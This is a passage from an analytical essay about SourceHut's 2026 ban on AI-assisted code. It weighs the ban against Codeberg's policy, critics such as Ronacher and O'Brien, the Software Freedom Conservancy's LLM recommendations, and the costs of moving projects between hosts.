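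The 2022 ban is a limited precedent for the AI rule. It concerned what a program was for, so someone writing a game or an email client could ignore it. The AI rule also covers how people write software, so it can affect any project on the site.

The AI rule is also more lenient in that an AI-assisted project can stay and keep its old code if its developers change how they work. A cryptocurrency project couldn't comply without becoming a different kind of project.

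### Predictable and neutral hosting

Ronacher wrote about Codeberg a month before SourceHut announced its rule, but his objections apply to any host. He accepts that Codeberg may run its service as it likes. He wrote that he doesn't need his infrastructure to be democratic, but he needs it to be predictable and "reasonably neutral" towards the open-source software it hosts. He thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less predictable and less neutral than a corporation, because a majority can decide that certain projects and people no longer belong.

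Ronacher would have preferred a harsher line to Codeberg's vague one. If Codeberg wanted no LLM involvement, he wrote, it should say so.

SourceHut comes close to deciding how its users write software. Ronacher couldn't estimate how much of his recent projects he had written himself, but he wouldn't need an estimate to know that SourceHut's rule required him to change how he worked or host his projects elsewhere. The rule is less predictable in unusual cases, because SourceHut is open to exceptions but hasn't said what would justify one.

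Users also want to know what a host will prohibit next. A programmer who joined SourceHut in 2018 could hardly have foreseen its bans on blockchain projects in 2022 and AI-assisted code in 2026. By the summer of 2026 there were more signs of the second ban, including the first one and DeVault's posts about crawlers and Vim. His test of expertise also helps users guess what comes next, since it makes a new rule about software more likely than one about foreign policy.

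SourceHut isn't neutral about AI and doesn't claim to be. Maganti (2026) defends such hosts in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*. After Codeberg's vote, many people reacted as if they had lost one of the few plausible replacements for GitHub. Maganti wasn't surprised, because Codeberg had always presented itself as an alternative with a mission. Maganti describes SourceHut as openly driven by values too. Its customers could therefore expect it to act on those values, even if they couldn't predict this particular rule.

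Some free software activists wouldn't want a neutral host. lumi's *The importance of communities around software* argues that a project's community matters more than its licence. A free licence doesn't show whether the project is inclusive, whether a corporation controls it or whether its developers endorse generative models. But lumi advises people to check each project for these things, which they can also do on a host that allows AI. This argument supports the right to form communities without AI more than it supports a rule for every project on a host.

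Ronacher's alternative, rules against spam and wasted resources, might not satisfy SourceHut. SourceHut began charging for CI to keep cryptocurrency miners off its computers, but about a year and a half later it banned cryptocurrency projects. Charging dealt with the wasted resources but could not address DeVault's ethical objection to the technology.

### Licences, terms and software freedom

SourceHut's rule is compatible with the freedom to use and change free software for any purpose, because that freedom comes from a program's licence, which governs what people may do with the code. The rule is part of SourceHut's terms of service, which govern what people may do on the company's computers.

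Suppose someone downloads a GPL program from SourceHut, has an LLM add a feature and publishes the result on GitHub. The licence allows this if they pass on the same freedoms, and SourceHut's terms don't forbid it. They would break the terms only by uploading the new feature to SourceHut. If the program's licence banned AI-assisted changes, the program would not be free software in the usual sense.

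Anyone who follows the licence conditions of SourceHut's own software can set up a copy that accepts vibe-coded projects, and SourceHut couldn't stop them. The ban therefore doesn't take away the legal freedoms that define free software.

Using those freedoms can still take a lot of work. *SourceHut account takeover via build logs (XSS in ansi2html.py)* (Arusekk, 2026) describes setting up a copy of SourceHut. The ready-made packages make this very easy on a machine with exactly the same version of Alpine Linux as the main site. Arusekk warns that on other versions or systems "you are on your own a bit" and may have to build the packages yourself.

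Arusekk also found a serious security hole that let anyone who could insert text into a build log take over the accounts of people who viewed the log, on the main site or on other copies. SourceHut's staff handle the fixes for such holes on the main site, but people who run their own copy have to notice and install them themselves.

Maganti has run a forge called Gitea for years and likes it for personal projects, but wouldn't use it for a project that needs help from strangers, because most people wouldn't create another account and learn how the site works just to report a small bug. SourceHut's software partly avoids this problem because people can send patches and bug reports by email without an account. But a new site still lacks GitHub's audience, and many programmers have never sent a patch by email.

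### Support for people on both sides

The Conservancy's recommendations try to serve people who reject LLMs as well as those who use them. The Conservancy announced them in *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) on 18 June, five weeks before Codeberg's news. They are written for projects and contributors, so they don't directly address whether a host should make such a rule.

The Conservancy lists its 14 recommendations in order of importance. In the first, it asks the community to support people who reject LLMs outright, "not just tolerate" them. In the second, it opposes forcing anyone to use these tools, as some employers do. SourceHut fits both recommendations well because it gives people who refuse AI a place where they are the norm.

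The third recommendation is that projects not shun contributors who use LLMs. A project with a total ban should treat an AI-assisted patch like any other inadequate first attempt, thanking the sender and gently explaining why it can't accept the patch. SourceHut likewise promises patience and action against harassment. Under another recommendation, full disclosure of AI use is a moral imperative. SourceHut's rule is harder to reconcile with that one, because anyone who discloses that they intend to keep using AI has to leave.

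The two organisations disagree most about compromise. The Conservancy detests proprietary tools, but thinks programmers may use an LLM where it can greatly speed up improvements to free software. Part of its argument is that free software developers have relied on proprietary tools for nearly fifty years. SourceHut could reply that old proprietary compilers weren't trained on those developers' work and didn't require new power stations. The Conservancy gives its advice as a temporary measure, and urges people with the right skills to build LLMs better suited to free software.

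The Software Freedom Conservancy announced the recommendations on social media, and many of the replies were hostile. One person said that refusing all AI-generated contributions was the minimum acceptable position. Another wrote that there is no ethical use of AI and promised to keep shunning people who use it. Bradley Kühn, the Conservancy's policy fellow, compared this to the way free software activists once shunned users of Apple and Microsoft products. He thinks many more people would use Linux today if activists had been kinder to those users. His critics replied that buying a MacBook mostly affects the buyer, whereas LLMs harm everyone.

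These replies show how angry some people are, but not how many agree with them, because people with strong feelings are more likely to respond.

One critic argued that freedom of association lets a project, as a group of people, exclude anyone who ignores its clearly stated wish not to receive LLM contributions. Kühn agreed, but wanted projects to do it kindly. The argument applies less well to a whole host, because two SourceHut customers may share nothing but a server, whereas the people who work on a project have chosen to work together. It applies better to Codeberg because its members voted, although their rule also covers people who aren't members.

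Another participant defended an honour system much like SourceHut's. They argued that a community can't establish whether someone used AI any more than whether they copied code from their employer, so it should state its values, rely on trust and remove people who have shown they can't be trusted.

### A barrier between free software and AI

In *On the Cordon Sanitaire between Free Software and AI*, the writer Danny O'Brien (2026) criticises both projects that refuse AI-assisted code and campaigns to boycott projects that accept it. A cordon sanitaire is a barrier against the spread of disease, and O'Brien calls this one "bad tactics". The essay describes free software as part of a larger effort to share knowledge that began in twentieth-century AI laboratories and continues with modern AI. O'Brien would rather campaign to keep AI output free of copyright and use AI tools to deal with the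 many poor contributions that exhaust maintainers.

A SourceHut user could accept this history and still object to the companies that now control most of the technology. O'Brien's proposal for maintainers is also largely untested, and a project that followed it would depend on AI to cope with a problem that AI had made worse.

O'Brien's second essay, *Forks and Spoons* (2026), is more favourable to separation. It praises the fork as a way for people who disagree to part without destroying each other's work. In 1992, a company tired of waiting for a new version of the GNU Emacs text editor released its own fork, Lucid Emacs. The two editors competed for two decades, and each copied the other's best ideas. In 1997, unhappy developers forked GCC, a widely used compiler, and two years later the original developers accepted the fork as the official version.

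O'Brien expects AI-friendly forks to have the advantage, at least at first, because their developers can work faster and can take code from the version without AI, while strict opponents of AI can't use code from the forks. But O'Brien isn't sure enough of this to bet the future of free software on one approach, and suggests trying both. That is a good argument for having a host like SourceHut, as long as other hosts allow AI.

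SourceHut's rule also allows more exchange of code than a strict boycott would. A fork could probably take AI-assisted fixes from the original project, just as a kernel developer's tree may contain them, although SourceHut hasn't addressed that case.

Cooperation becomes harder when people want to send work in the other direction. For example, a photo program on GitHub might rely on an image library on SourceHut. If the program's developer finds a crash in the library and a coding agent writes a working fix, SourceHut's rule doesn't allow the developer to send that fix to the library's mailing list, even if the library's maintainer would welcome it. The developer can report the bug in their own words and leave the fix to the maintainer, or rewrite the fix by hand. If both seem like too much trouble, the developer may keep a private, fixed copy of the library, and its other users would still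 have the bug.

### Departures and arrivals

Hårek is the clearest known example of a user who left SourceHut over the rule, but agreed that it made sense for SourceHut to expect compliance without searching projects. Hårek worried about having to judge every push. SourceHut could answer that users can ask the staff about doubtful cases, and that anyone who writes everything by hand has nothing to wonder about. That wouldn't have helped Hårek much, because some of Hårek's regular uses were allowed and others weren't, and even a simple rule can still require many small decisions from someone who uses an LLM all day.

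Hårek also called the rule an "excuse to leave and try something new". The rule was evidently the immediate reason for leaving, but someone perfectly happy with the service might have stayed and adjusted.

People also leave SourceHut for reasons unrelated to AI. In *I no longer maintain my Emacs projects on SourceHut* (2024), the developer of several Emacs packages describes problems with the email workflow. Users often wrote to the developer privately or sent replies that bypassed the mailing list. The packages' official home was SourceHut, but many people used the copies on GitHub, and users of one site often didn't know what was happening on the other. This happened more than two years before the AI rule. Projects that left SourceHut in late 2026 may have had similar reasons, so a list of them wouldn't show how many left because of the rule.

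There is even less evidence of projects moving to SourceHut because of the new terms. O'Brien mentions Human Emacs, a SourceHut project that plans to fork GNU Emacs if the GNU Project doesn't adopt a strong enough policy against AI. The project suits the terms, but nothing shows that its developer chose SourceHut for that reason. O'Brien also links to several other AI-free forks that are on Codeberg, so people who want to avoid AI evidently don't need a host as strict as SourceHut.

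One known departure and no confirmed arrivals are too little evidence to tell whether the rule has helped or hurt SourceHut. Most people don't announce that they've left a code host or explain why they chose one. SourceHut could publish its number of paying users before and after September, but it would still have to ask people why they joined or left.

### The cost of changing the rules

The export tools preserve most of a project's data, but other websites still link to the old bug reports, and Linux distributions may still download each release from the old address. Contributors also have to learn where to send their patches. A small project might finish the move in a weekend, while a large one could need months and may lose a few occasional contributors who never notice the new address.

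Hosting a project in two places would avoid a sudden move, but as the Emacs developer found, someone then has to keep the copies in sync and answer people on both sites.

Users would have faced few of these difficulties if SourceHut had banned AI-assisted code from the start, because people who wanted to use AI would have gone elsewhere. Much of the unfairness comes from changing the rule after people had built their projects around the service. LLM coding tools barely existed in 2018, so SourceHut couldn't have warned its first users about them. It can only make the change easier, and it has done this fairly well by exempting old code and setting no fixed deadline for moving.

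Paying customers have one more reason to complain, since they helped fund a service that no longer accepts their work. The announcement doesn't mention refunds. Subscriptions are only €4 to €12 a month, so offering to refund unused time would be a cheap way to show good faith.

### Can a small host's refusal matter?

SourceHut's direct effect on the climate is tiny. If the rule made all 35,877 people registered in March 2023 give up heavy use of coding agents, they would save about 10.8 million kWh a year, based on the 300 kWh each implied by Couch's estimate. That is roughly what 1,000 American households use in a year, and 0.002% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The real saving must be much smaller, because many users never used agents and those who leave can keep using them elsewhere.

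DeVault's argument about institutions therefore depends on their influence over others. A public refusal may encourage other hosts to do the same, or make individual programmers reconsider using LLMs. The best evidence of such influence is SourceHut's own decision, because Codeberg's vote prompted it to act on an idea it had been considering for some time. But both are small hosts whose members or staff already disliked LLMs, while GitHub keeps adding AI features and rebuilding its servers to handle more agents.

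SourceHut's small size also makes its rule easier to defend. If a programmer it turns away can use GitHub, a self-hosted site or another forge, they lose some time but can still publish. If GitHub made the same rule, millions of people would have to move at once, and many would lose the audience that finds their work. SourceHut's defense weakens as more hosts follow its example, because programmers who disagree have fewer places to go.

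A different kind of code host could make such refusals less disruptive. Bojlén (2026), in *The forge we deserve*, recommends Tangled, a service that separates the storage of projects from the website where people find them. Users can keep their repositories, bug reports and comments on their own server or a shared one, and the website gathers everything in one place. Bojlén was writing about GitHub's problems before either AI ban, but the same design would let a project turned away by a server that bans AI move to another server without disappearing from the shared website or asking its contributors to open new accounts. The website's operators could still refuse to list AI-assisted projects, but because Tangled is open source, someone else could start a website that lists them.
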